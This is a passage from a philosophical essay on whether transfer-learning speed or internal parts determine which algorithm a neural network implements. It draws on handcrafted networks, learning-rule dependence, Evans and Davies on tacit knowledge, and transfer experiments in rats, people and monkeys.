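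The decoding result is more informative here than it was for 2x+2. A network with a joint detector does not need to distinguish squares from circles, so it could discard that information, and a decoder would then do worse. But it could also keep all the details of the shape in its earlier layers and use the joint detector only near its output. The paper gives decoding results for three of the four layers before each network's output. If the omitted layer is the last of the four, it is where the network would most likely stop distinguishing the shapes.

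Decoding accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a network represents something. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output both a simple feature of its input and a complicated one, and did so perfectly on new inputs. But in its last hidden layer, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the complicated one for only about 5%. Under RSA, such a network looked very similar to networks that had learned only the simple feature, and very different from those that had learned only the complicated one.

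An earlier study by the same group, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that these differences in strength affect which features a model uses when it learns a later task. This suggests another explanation for the image results. Two networks might both distinguish squares from circles, one strongly and the other weakly. A decoder could succeed with both, but fine-tuning would use the stronger signal sooner. The networks would then differ in degree, even though Morrison and colleagues might say that one has separate detectors and the other has a joint detector.

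Interchange interventions would test the distinction more directly. In a network with separate detectors, an experimenter should be able to replace the state for "circle" without disturbing the one for "square". A network with a joint detector would have only one state to replace. Morrison and colleagues tried neither this nor the gradient-based measures that helped Zhong and colleagues sort trained networks automatically by algorithm. Their results therefore show that several common parts-based methods missed the difference, but not whether stronger ones would find it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers who use interventions can still overlook parts that contribute to the network's behaviour, because they usually intervene on features they have already found by other means.

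Morrison and colleagues accept that future methods might find what they could not: parts that match the algorithms they attributed to the networks. They suggest looking for such methods by working backwards from the groups that transfer learning reveals. For example, someone could search for a new measure of similarity that separates the 13 networks from the 54. This seems worth trying, but someone who tried enough measures would find one that separated them by luck, so the measure would also have to work on networks that weren't used in the search.

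A defender of the parts-based standard can reasonably say that these experiments give little reason to think the parts are missing. In the algebra experiment, decoding and RSA were poorly suited to distinguishing the two algorithms. Lampinen and colleagues also give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each encrypted intermediate result corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but a linear decoder couldn't read it. Trained networks probably don't work this way, since such calculations are too slow for many practical uses. But the example shows that a system can have a counterpart for every step even when ordinary methods find none.

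On this view, the 67 algorithm attributions in the first experiment are hypotheses that still need independent support. A network does learn 4x+4 faster than 4x+2, but this doesn't establish that the network adds 1 before it doubles.

Someone who prefers the transfer-learning standard can reply that the experiments found differences between networks that perform the task equally well, and that the usual analyses would have missed them. Anyone planning to train these networks further would want to know about those differences, whether or not anybody found matching parts. If learning speed also makes it true that a network implements an algorithm, nobody needed to find matching parts to justify saying so. But the two small models above would then implement different algorithms, even though multiplying two of the first model's numbers by 4 and dividing the third by 4 turns it into the second.

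## Whether an algorithm can depend on the learning rule

Two networks that give the same answers can differ in how fast they learn new tasks. A single network can also learn new tasks at different speeds from the same starting weights, depending on the learning rule. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand to show this. By the transfer-learning standard, it implements one algorithm under one learning rule and a different algorithm under another.

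### A network with two weights

The network has two inputs, x and a constant 1, and a single output. Each input has a weight of 2, so the output is 2·x + 2·1. For the input 4, it adds 8 and 2 to get 10. No part of the network computes x+1, so by the parts-based standard it implements 2x+2, however it is trained later.

Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned this network in two ways. With ordinary gradient descent on the mean squared error, the network learned 4x+2 faster than 4x+4. When they added a penalty equal to the distance between the two weights, a technique called soft weight sharing, it learned 4x+4 faster. By the transfer-learning standard, the network implements 2x+2 under the first rule and 2(x+1) under the second.

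The penalty has this effect because 4x+4 needs both weights to be 4, which costs nothing, while 4x+2 needs weights of 4 and 2, which the penalty pulls together. But the penalty does more than slow the network down. Call the weight on x w, the weight on the constant c, and the strength of the penalty λ. For the task 4x+2, with inputs from −50 to 50 as in the algebra experiment, training reduces the quantity

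833(w−4)² + (c−2)² + λ|w−c|.

If λ is below about 4, this is smallest when c is 2+λ/2 and w is very slightly under 4, so the penalty moves the constant away from its correct starting value of 2. If λ is above about 4, both weights end up close to 4, and a network trained on 4x+2 learns something very close to 4x+4.

The next table shows the mean squared error for λ = 1, with the same step size of 0.0003 as in the earlier calculations.

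| Training steps | Error on 4x+2 | Error on 4x+4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Here, which task the network learns faster depends on when training stops. The error on 4x+2 falls below 0.05 after nine steps, stays there for nearly 1,000 steps, and then climbs towards 0.25. The error on 4x+4 becomes the lower of the two only after about 1,800 steps. Morrison and colleagues don't give the strength of their penalty or the range of inputs, so their result could reflect slow learning of 4x+2, an inability to learn it, or both.

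2(x+1) is also probably not the best match for the second rule. A network that implements 2(x+1) can reach both 4x+2 and 2x+4, but the penalised network settles before reaching either. It behaves more like kx+k, which uses one stored number twice. This is expected, because soft weight sharing pushes two weights towards a single value.

A defender of the parts-based standard could dismiss the example more simply, by pointing out that the penalty changes the training objective. The network therefore isn't learning the same task by a different rule. A better example would keep the objective the same and change only the learning rule.

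### The same goal by another route

When training corrects a network's output for one input, the outputs for other inputs change too, because they depend on the same weights. The tangent kernel measures this side effect. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂f(x)/∂θ<sub>i</sub>)(∂f(x′)/∂θ<sub>i</sub>),

where f is the network's output and the θ<sub>i</sub> are its adjustable numbers. Each factor is the amount by which an output changes per small change in one of those numbers. A small correction at x′ changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′).

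The additive network wx+c with w = 2 and c = 2 computes the same function, 2x+2, as a(x+b) with a = 2 and b = 1, but the same training example can change their outputs differently. The kernel is xx′+1 for the additive network and (x+1)(x′+1)+4 for the other. If a training example raises the output for 3, the additive network's output for −1 goes down, because the kernel there is −3+1 = −2, while the other network's output for −1 goes up, because its kernel is 4×0+4 = 4.

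The additive network can acquire the second kernel without any change to its parts. Let g<sub>w</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> be the changes that ordinary gradient descent would make to w and c. A new rule could instead change w by g<sub>w</sub> + g<sub>c</sub> and c by g<sub>w</sub> + 5g<sub>c</sub>, which amounts to multiplying the gradient by the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 5]]. The kernel becomes

xx′ + x + x′ + 5 = (x+1)(x′+1) + 4,

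so the additive network starts to learn any new task exactly as a(x+b) would. The rule has no penalty. It reduces the same error as gradient descent, and it stops at the same weights, since both changes are zero only when g<sub>w</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are zero.

| Network and rule | Steps to learn 4x+2 | Steps to learn 4x+4 |
|---|---|---|
| wx+c, ordinary gradient descent | 9 | about 3,650 |
| wx+c, gradient multiplied by the matrix | about 915 | 9 |
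| a(x+b), ordinary gradient descent | about 230 | 9 |

The order reverses because g<sub>w</sub> is far larger than g<sub>c</sub> at first, and the new rule adds g<sub>w</sub> to both weights. As w rises from 2 to 4, c rises with it, which is right for 4x+4, but for 4x+2 c then has to come slowly back down.

The second and third rows differ because the kernel of a(x+b) changes as a and b change, while the matrix stays fixed. A more elaborate rule could recalculate the matrix at every step from the current weights, as [[1, c/w], [c/w, (c/w)²+w²]]. If the steps are small and w doesn't reach zero, the additive network would then follow the same course as a(x+b) on every task. A network with the parts of 2x+2 would therefore have the complete transfer profile of 2(x+1), and fine-tuning experiments couldn't distinguish the two.

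One could object that this rule introduces the second algorithm, because the ratio c/w, which is the 1 in 2(x+1), appears in the rule but nowhere in the network. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help the transfer-learning standard much. If the rule can supply the missing part of an algorithm, fine-tuning measures the network and the rule together.

Less contrived rules can have the same effect. Engineers often fine-tune only some of a network's layers. The earlier model computes h = ux+b and then outputs vh. With u = 1, b = 1 and v = 2, it adds 1 and then doubles. If training changes only v, the slope and the constant stay equal, so the model learns 4x+4 quickly and can never learn 4x+2. If training changes only u and b, it learns 4x+2 quickly and 4x+4 slowly. The choice of which layer to train therefore determines which algorithm the standard attributes to the model.

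*The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) analyzes how the learning rule affects networks with extremely wide layers. It compares gradient descent with several rules that researchers consider more plausible for brains, and defines an "effective" tangent kernel for each. Each layer contributes a product of two factors to the kernel. The first is how similar the layer's activity is for the two inputs the kernel compares. The second is how well the error signal that the rule sends to the layer above agrees with the one gradient descent would send.

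Two networks with identical weights share the first factor but can differ in the second. In the lazy regime, where a network's internal features barely change during training, the kernel stays fixed, and two of the alternative rules can learn only through the last layer's features, which is the same restriction as training only v. In the rich regime, where the features do change, the kernel changes with them, and Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the rules produced substantially different representations. So the dependence on the rule isn't limited to networks with two weights.

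### How the size of the weights affects speed

Even under a fixed learning rule, a network's learning speed depends on things that seem to have little to do with its algorithm. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by u and then by v computes y = uvx, so it doubles its input whenever uv = 2. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so uv changes at a rate proportional to u² + v². If the weights are equal, each is about 1.41 and this sum is 4. If u is 10 and v is 0.2, the sum is about 100, and the network starts to learn a new slope about 25 times as fast.

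This can change the order of the learning speeds as well as the overall pace. A change in overall pace alone would not affect a transfer profile, which consists of relative speeds, but a change in order does. In the next table, each step changes a weight by 0.0001 times the other weight times the remaining error in the slope. A network counts as having learned a task when its slope is within 0.04 of the target.

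| Starting weights | u²+v² | Steps to learn 4x | Steps to learn 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = v ≈ 1.41 | 4 | about 5,740 | about 2,100 |
| u = 10, v = 0.2 | about 100 | about 390 | about 575 |

The first network learns 20x faster than 4x, although the multiplier has to change much more. Both of its weights grow as the slope grows, which speeds up learning, and this growth starts sooner when the target is 20x. In the second network, u is already so large that further growth makes little difference, and 20x takes longer than 4x. Both tasks require one change from 2x, so we can't predict which will be learned faster from the number of changes. Predicting from the size of the change gives the wrong order for the first network.

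One could reply that the networks implement different algorithms, since one multiplies by 10 and then by 0.2 while the other multiplies by 1.41 twice. On that view there would be endlessly many algorithms for doubling a number, because u could have any value except zero, and few people would want to use them to explain anything.

The equations behind this table come from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies deep linear networks. Each unit in these networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single layer could compute the same function as any number of layers. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in a review of this work that the extra layers still change the course of learning dramatically. Saxe and colleagues found long periods with almost no improvement, followed by sudden drops in error, much as in ordinary non-linear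 networks.

They also found that the difference u²−v² stays constant during training if the steps are small. A network that starts out unbalanced by this measure stays unbalanced, and fine-tuning will not remove the effect. If training starts from small random weights, the layers end up roughly balanced because the difference starts out small.

Morrison and colleagues cite this work for the insight that linear networks with the same input-output mapping can have different transfer profiles. The experiments Saxe and colleagues describe mostly compare networks of different depths and starting weights, but their equations do imply this. The equations don't show that the differences reveal algorithms, because learning speed in them depends on the sizes of the weights and the statistics of the data, and no term measures how much a procedure changes.

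How quickly a network learns a new task depends on the data as well as the weights. Saxe and colleagues considered networks that first learn to reproduce their inputs and then learn a new task. The first stage prepares a network for fast learning only if the main ways the inputs vary match the ways that matter for the new task. This was approximately true for pictures of handwritten digits, and a five-layer linear network learned to classify them faster after such pretraining, even counting the pretraining time. This result doesn't contradict Morrison, who accepts that training data matter, but anyone who uses his definition to report a network's algorithm has to report a good deal besides the network.

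Braun and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a real system could have weights as lopsided as 10 and 0.2. They worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a given task with the smallest possible error, and found that the weights can vary enormously. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the hidden activity for those items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. Neither good performance on new inputs nor resistance to noise in the inputs rules out such arrangements.

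In the network uvx, the sum u²+v² sets both the learning speed and the sensitivity to noise in the weights, because small independent disturbances to u and v give the slope a variance proportional to that sum. The network with weights of 10 and 0.2 at first learns about 25 times as fast as one with the same slope and equal weights, but noise also produces about 25 times as much variance in its slope. Braun and colleagues show that in general the most robust two-layer linear networks all have the same pattern of distances between their hidden responses, and that the task determines this pattern. They suggest that pressure for robustness may be why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations.

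A brain with noisy synapses might have no room for arbitrary differences in scale, which would help the transfer-learning standard. But maximal robustness to noise would also remove the differences in learning speed that the standard uses to tell networks apart. The most robust linear networks for a task differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden activity, and gradient descent on a rotated network produces the same outputs at every step. Any two of them would therefore learn at the same speed on any new task that uses the same inputs. Their input-output mapping would determine their transfer profile, and fine-tuning could not sort them into groups as it sorted the 100 networks that compute 2x+2. So linear networks with the same function differ in learning speed only because some are less robust than they could be. This may not be true of the 100 networks, which had three hidden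 layers of non-linear units.

### Whether the dependence refutes the standard

Two copies of the handcrafted network could run on two computers that differ only in a program that has not yet run. The first computer's program will fine-tune its network by gradient descent, and the second's will use the matrix rule. Both networks receive the input 4, multiply it by 2, add 2 and output 10. But if transfer learning determines which algorithm a network implements, the first network doubled and then added 2, while the second added 1 and then doubled. An engineer would then be able to switch a network from one algorithm to the other by editing the program, without changing the network.

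This is a serious problem if an algorithm is supposed to explain an answer. The two copies went through the same states for the same reasons, so the explanation for why they answered 10 must be the same for both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what a mental state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements, because the algorithm helps to pick out the system's causally relevant variables. If so, and if the algorithm depends on the learning rule, then editing the training code could change what a network's states represent without changing what the network does. Morrison could avoid this by denying that representation depends on algorithms in his sense. He would then need another account of representation, because he describes algorithms as operations on representations.

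Morrison calls the dependence on learning rules "surprising" but less objectionable than it first appears. He pictures an algorithm's parameters as knobs, which suggests a possible defence. If the knobs emerge from the process that adjusts the weights, we should expect a different process to have different knobs. On this view, a network and its learning rule together implement an algorithm.

Many real properties are relative in this way. Salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, yet solubility is a real property and neither liquid gives the wrong result. Similarly, the handcrafted network could implement 2x+2 relative to gradient descent and 2(x+1) relative to the matrix rule, without contradiction.

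The comparison makes the standard consistent, but it no longer answers the original question, because which algorithm a network implements now depends on the learning rule. A brain comes with its own rule, but engineers choose the rule for an artificial network, and they often use one for the original training and another for fine-tuning. Some rules, such as natural gradient descent, would nearly eliminate the distinction.

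Morrison could restore a single answer by considering only the learning rule that originally trained the network. This would work for the 100 networks in the algebra experiment. But the handcrafted network would then have no algorithm, because nobody trained it, and two networks with identical weights could implement different algorithms because their training histories differed.

Defenders of the parts-based standard have a smaller version of the same problem. They could treat w and c as the real parts, rather than w and c/w, because training adjusts w and c. But under the recalculated matrix rule, training behaves as if it adjusted w and c/w, so a defender who relied on that reason would also have to change which algorithm they attribute to the network when the rule changes. A better reason is that the network multiplies x by w and then adds c whether or not it ever learns anything, but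 this reason is easy to apply only in a network this simple.

Morrison and colleagues also describe a more modest position. Someone who thinks that parts determine the algorithm can say that transfer learning gives the wrong result for the handcrafted network under the second rule because the network's size and the rule are both unusual. Transfer learning could still be reliable in general, as a thermometer is reliable even though it gives a false reading in direct sunlight. This seems the most sensible reaction to the example, but it requires some account of which rules are unusual, and the case of training only v suggests that a common practice can also give misleading results.

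Dependence on the learning rule is not a problem for claims about how a network will adapt, because those claims are about the network and its training together. But it is a serious objection to the stronger view that learning speed makes it true that a network computes its present answers one way rather than another.

### Switching learning off

The 2024 definition already had difficulty with networks that cannot learn, and its dependence on the learning rule makes the difficulty worse. Suppose an engineer slows the handcrafted network's learning instead of freezing it all at once. If she multiplies every correction by 0.001, the network needs roughly 1,000 times as many steps for each task, but it still learns 4x+2 before 4x+4. The relative speeds hardly change even if she multiplies by a millionth or a billionth, so under the definition the algorithm should stay the same. If she multiplies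 by zero, the network learns nothing, so there are no relative speeds to compare and the network no longer implements the algorithm, even though its answers haven't changed.

The handcrafted network has no original learning rule to restore, so asking how it would learn if someone unfroze it doesn't settle which algorithm it implements. By the transfer-learning standard, it will implement 2x+2 if the engineer switches on gradient descent and 2(x+1) if she switches on the matrix rule, and nothing about the network favours either rule before she chooses.

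If algorithms are relative to learning rules, this puzzle goes away. A frozen network would still implement 2x+2 relative to gradient descent, just as salt in a dry jar is still soluble in water. But the network would at the same time implement 2(x+1) relative to the matrix rule, kx+k relative to a strong penalty, and other algorithms relative to rules that nobody has invented, all while carrying out one multiplication and one addition.

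Engineers usually freeze a language model's weights while it answers users. On the parts-based standard, freezing makes no difference, and the algorithm is still there for a researcher to find in the fixed weights. If algorithms are instead defined relative to a learning rule, claims about a frozen model's algorithm can still be true, but they describe what would happen if somebody retrained the model, not how it reached the answer a user is asking about.

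## Transfer as evidence of parts

Frozen networks and interchangeable learning rules are a serious problem only for Morrison's stronger claim, that learning speed makes it true that a network implements an algorithm. An intermediate position avoids both problems. On this view, a common internal cause makes the attribution true. Such a cause is a single state or mechanism that contributes to many of the system's responses, so changing it should change all those responses together. The way a system learns new tasks is therefore good evidence of which common causes it has.

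Morrison and colleagues say it is tempting to understand their method as using transfer to test for parts. They name the philosopher Martin Davies and several researchers on Bayesian perception as having suggested such a test.

### Two uses of the same result

Suppose a network learns 4x+4 faster than 4x+2. One researcher could use this result as evidence, inferring that the network probably contains a state for x+1, while another could use the same result constitutively, holding that implementing 2(x+1) means learning such tasks faster.

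The evidential use infers from faster learning that a network has a particular state, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often that inference is wrong. If 90% of networks with a state for x+1 learn 4x+4 faster, and 30% of networks without one do too, then faster learning triples the odds that a network has the state. If the second figure were 60%, the odds would rise by only half. Nobody knows either figure for the 100 networks that compute 2x+2, because measuring them would require networks whose parts researchers had already identified by other means. The constitutive use doesn't need these figures because it defines having the state as learning faster. An experimenter could still measure learning speed badly, but a correct measurement would settle whether the network has the state.

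When transfer is used as evidence of a network's internal parts, the learning rule is a condition of the measurement, and the experimenter has to allow for its effect. But if transfer is taken to define what it means to implement an algorithm, the learning rule helps determine whether the network implements it.

Anyone who treats transfer as evidence of a common cause, and says that this cause makes the attribution true, has to say what counts as a common cause. They therefore also face the problem of contrived mappings. Philosophers of language faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to say what it takes for a speaker to know one theory of a language rather than another.

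### A hundred sentences

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English by different systems of grammar. The systems allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys at both schools end up sounding alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that each system fits what all the boys say but guides only the half who were taught it.

Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, looked for a way to settle such cases using a language with only 100 sentences. Each sentence joins one of ten names to one of ten predicates, as in "John is bald". One theory of this language lists the 100 meanings. Another derives them from 21 axioms: ten give the person each name refers to, ten give the condition for each predicate to apply, and one makes a sentence true if its predicate applies to the person named. Both theories assign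 the same meanings, so a speaker who understands every sentence fits both.

Evans held that a speaker could still tacitly know one theory and not the other. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that Evans meant dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, where each disposition is an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Tacitly knowing the list requires 100 such states, while the other theory requires 20, one for each word. Two of these 20 states together cause the speaker's response to any sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences. Evans didn't mean that she believes the axioms, because a belief can serve many projects and this information serves only her speaking and understanding.

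Suppose she now meets an eleventh name in "Kim is bald" and learns what the sentence means. If she has a state for each word, she should immediately understand "Kim is happy" and the other eight sentences about Kim. If she stores whole sentences, she still has to learn those nine.

Losing a word should provide similar evidence. If a speaker has a single state for "bald" and loses it, she will lose all ten sentences that contain the word. A speaker who stores whole sentences could lose any ten, and if she lost them at random, the probability that all ten shared a name or a predicate would be about one in 870 billion.

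Evans held a version of the intermediate position about language. He thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would be decisive, but that until someone had such an account, patterns of acquisition and loss would be strong evidence.

### When forgetting misleads

But brain damage is rarely random. Martin Davies (1987) imagined a speaker who stores the plain list, with each meaning in its own cell of a ten-by-ten grid. The cells need two kinds of nutrient, and we can picture one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the "bald" column fails, she forgets all ten sentences about baldness, as if she had lost a single state for the word. Her pattern of loss fits the 21-axiom theory, even though she stores only the list.

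According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on this debate, Davies thought the case did not count as tacit knowledge because the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore looked at how a speaker revises what she knows. Correcting this speaker about the meaning of "John is bald" changes only one cell, whereas the same correction would change how a speaker with a single state for "bald" understands all ten sentences.

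Davies also wanted to distinguish the 21-axiom theory, which has a separate rule for combining words, from one with 20 axioms, in which each predicate's axiom includes that rule. In his subtitle, he asks whether a five percent difference can matter, and the next table shows how it could. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which speakers start using every sentence to deny what it used to assert.

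| Change in the language | Axioms to add or revise in the list | In the 21-axiom theory | In the 20-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A new meaning for "bald" | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Every sentence becomes a denial | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Morrison counts changes to 2x+2 and 2(x+1) in the same way. But Davies required more than the right pattern of changes. According to Heal's (1994) summary in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, he required each proposition of the theory to have a separate counterpart in the speaker that mediates between her premises and her conclusions. The causal relations among these counterparts must also match the logical relations within the theory.

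One question in the blog post is why nobody could invent a nutrient case for revision too. Such a case seems easy to invent. If the speaker with the grid also had a mechanism that copied any correction to the other nine cells in the same column, she would revise her understanding of "bald" everywhere at once while still looking up each sentence separately. Someone who holds the intermediate position can say that she still has only the list, provided the common cause has to help produce her present understanding of the sentences, because the copying mechanism helps only when she learns.

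### What a common cause represents

Wright accepts that evidence of learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that it would favour a theory about meanings. If all ten sentences about John are learned and lost together, one could keep the list and add that understanding them involves a single brain state. The evidence doesn't require that state to represent John. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if it has to yield the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about.

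Miller's reply may be enough for a theory of language, but not for an algorithm, whose steps have to operate on representations. Transfer can show that ten responses share a cause without showing what the cause represents. Establishing what it represents requires other evidence, such as an interchange intervention that makes the system treat one thing as another.

Wright also noticed that Evans counted 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. Evans's dispositions for names and predicates already guarantee that the speaker combines them correctly, so the axiom about combination is redundant. This is a gap in Evans's account. In a neural network, the counterpart of a rule for combining two values may be a pattern of connections rather than another state, and a search only for states would miss it.

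A more basic disagreement is about which evidence comes first. Wright thinks Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiological evidence as decisive, because patterns of learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory researchers accept. That may be true of language, but it isn't true of the fly's compass, where researchers watched the bump of activity and moved it with light without needing to know how quickly flies learn.

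Heal, who thinks Davies's account is the best available, uses an example to show how broad it is. She imagines someone who can consult a spare heart inside her body to predict how other people's hearts will react to climbing three flights of stairs. The heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a whole class of her predictions, so on Davies's account she has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal accepts this result and uses it to argue that people who predict one another's thoughts by using their own minds as a model would also count as having a tacit theory of minds. Even if it seems odd to call a spare heart knowledge, it can still be described as an analogue computer for heart rates, so the example is a weak objection to a similar account of algorithms.

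Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objected that Davies's criterion puts networks with distributed representations in the same class as look-up tables. Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that large language models can meet Davies's conditions because of certain features of their architecture. This disagreement is about internal causes. Learning speeds could help settle it but would not be enough on their own.

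### Rats that learned without a reward

Psychologists had been using transfer in this way long before Evans. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. Until then the third group made many more errors than the first, but on the twelfth day it did about as well.

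The third group had evidently learned something about the maze before their behaviour showed it. Tolman called this latent learning. In *Cognitive maps in rats and men* (1948), he argued that rats build a map of their surroundings rather than just learning which way to turn at each point.

The sudden improvement doesn't show that the rats had a map of the maze. A rat could have stored a list of 14 separate facts, such as which alley at the third junction is a dead end, and started using them once it had a reason to reach the exit. This list would produce the same drop in errors.

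A maze with new routes was a better test. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in spatial learning*, trained rats to reach food by a single roundabout path, then blocked it and opened 18 others that fanned out from the start. The most popular path, chosen by 36% of the rats, led almost directly to where the food had been. A memorized list of turns would not have helped them, because none of the old turns was available. But a lamp had stood near the food, and a rat that headed for the light would have made the same choice. The result is therefore evidence that the rats had a map only if something rules out that explanation.

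### Reversing a rule or replacing it

Howard and Tracy Kendler designed a comparison that comes closer to Morrison's. A subject first learns to choose large objects over small ones, whatever their colour. The experimenter then changes the rule without warning. In a reversal shift, the small objects become correct. In a non-reversal shift, the correct choice depends on colour instead, so black objects, for example, are correct at either size.

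| Object | First rule | After a reversal shift | After a non-reversal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | correct | wrong | correct |
| Large white | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Small black | wrong | correct | correct |
| Small white | wrong | correct | wrong |

If the subject has learned a separate response to each object, a reversal requires four changes and a non-reversal shift only two, so the non-reversal shift should be easier. If the subject has instead learned to respond to size, and then to choose "large", a reversal changes only the second step. A non-reversal shift also requires a new first step, so the reversal should be easier.

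The Kendlers reviewed the results in *Vertical and horizontal processes in problem solving* (1962). Rats learned non-reversal shifts faster, and college students learned reversals faster. Kindergarten children as a group showed little difference, but those who had learned the first rule quickly tended to behave like the students, and the slower ones more like the rats. The Kendlers concluded that older children and adults have an intermediate step between seeing an object and choosing it.

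In 1955, Howard Kendler and May D'Amato had already found that students learned a reversal faster than a non-reversal shift even when the experiment removed accidental successes. This counts against a simpler explanation for the students' results, in which accidental successes slow learning after a non-reversal shift. Someone who keeps choosing large objects after such a shift is still right about half the time, which could keep the old habit going.

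We can learn less from the results about what the intermediate step is. The Kendlers thought it was often a word that the child says silently, such as "big". Other psychologists thought it was a shift of attention to one feature of the object. Both explanations predict fast reversals. Experiments on rats, which have no words, give some support to the attention explanation. Reid found in 1953 that rats learned a reversal faster if they had kept practising the first rule long after mastering it, though later experimenters did not always get this result. When the effect does occur, the extra practice barely changes the rats' choices but helps them learn a new rule faster, so a test of their choices alone would miss it.

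### Old lessons in a new combination

Perception researchers became interested in transfer for a similar reason. Bayesian decision theory describes the best way to act on uncertain information. It combines a prior (how likely each possibility was beforehand), the sensory evidence, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. People often perform close to this ideal, which has led some researchers to conclude that the brain carries out the Bayesian calculation.

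In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (2009), Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian argued that near-ideal performance is weak evidence that an observer uses Bayesian decision theory. They described a process that hardly resembles it but still combines visual cues almost perfectly. They proposed testing for transfer instead. If an observer represents priors and costs separately, she should be able to use a familiar prior with a familiar cost the first time they occur together.

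A small calculation shows what this involves. Suppose an observer receives a noisy signal that averages 1 when a target is present and −1 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1. She should report a target when the signal exceeds

½ ln(odds against a target × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

| Condition | Odds against a target | Relative cost of a false alarm | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
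| First training condition | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Second training condition | 1 | 4 | 0.69 |
| New combination | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |

An observer who learned a cutoff for each training condition by trial and error would have no cutoff for the new combination. The most obvious guess is 0.69, since it was correct in both training conditions. An observer who represents the odds and costs separately can compute the correct cutoff, 1.39, without further trial and error.

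But a successful first attempt would not prove that she represents odds or costs. She might have stored two adjustments, "raise the cutoff by 0.69 when targets are rare" and "raise it by 0.69 when false alarms are expensive", and added them. This is Wright's objection again, since the test can show that there are two separate causes, but not what they represent. Doubling the signal's standard deviation could help distinguish these possibilities, because the best cutoff would rise to 5.55, while someone who only added the two adjustments would stay at 1.39.

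People sometimes transfer what they have learned in this way. In experiments by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003), people earned points by touching a small green disc on a screen within 700 milliseconds and could lose points by touching a red disc that overlapped it. They had first practised the movement without penalties. Once penalties applied, they shifted their aim away from the red disc by close to the ideal amount, with no sign of gradual trial and error.

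*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) reported a less encouraging result. People learned where a hidden target tended to be and combined this with a rough clue to its position, a cluster of dots. When a new, less reliable kind of cluster appeared, they should have relied on the dots less from the start. They did so significantly only in a second experiment, where the researchers told them how variable the target's positions were, and they still fell well short of the ideal. People may therefore use separate representations in one task and not in another. Or they may have had the right parts but misjudged the new dots.

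### Learning to move a cursor

All these experiments infer an internal cause from behaviour. To test whether this inference is reliable, researchers need a system whose internal structure they measured before learning began. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues came close to this with two monkeys in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014).

The researchers recorded from roughly 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in each monkey's motor cortex. A computer translated the activity into the movement of a cursor, and the monkey earned a reward by steering the cursor to a target. The neurons varied together, and about ten dimensions captured most of the variation they shared. The activity therefore stayed near a ten-dimensional surface within a space of about 90 dimensions, one for each neuron or group. The researchers call this surface the intrinsic manifold.

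An example with two neurons shows why such a surface might matter. Suppose the neurons always fire at the same rate, and the cursor's speed depends on the sum of their rates. If the computer then makes a higher sum move the cursor left instead of right, the monkey can succeed with the patterns it already produces. If the speed depends instead on the difference between the rates, the cursor will not move until the monkey learns to make the neurons fire at different rates.

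Each day began with a mapping that the monkey could use easily, and the computer then switched to a new one. Some new mappings changed how the existing patterns moved the cursor but left the manifold intact. Others rearranged the contributions of individual neurons, so that good control required patterns off the manifold. The researchers chose mappings of both kinds that disrupted performance by similar amounts at first. Within a few hours, the monkeys usually regained much of their control under the first kind of mapping but made little progress with the second.

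In this case, learning speed did track a structure that the researchers had measured in advance, and later work by members of the same group suggests why. In *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), Golub, Sadtler and colleagues found that monkeys learned the easier mappings by reusing the same activity patterns for different intended movements. But when Oby, Golub and colleagues trained monkeys on the harder mappings over several days, in gradual steps, the monkeys learned to produce new patterns (*New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, 2019). A transfer profile from a single afternoon would have made those mappings look almost unlearnable.

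This is good evidence that structure and learning speed are linked, but limited evidence for the method Morrison and colleagues propose. Sadtler and colleagues started with the structure and predicted which mappings would be hard to learn. Inferring the structure from slow learning is less reliable, because a mapping can be hard for other reasons.

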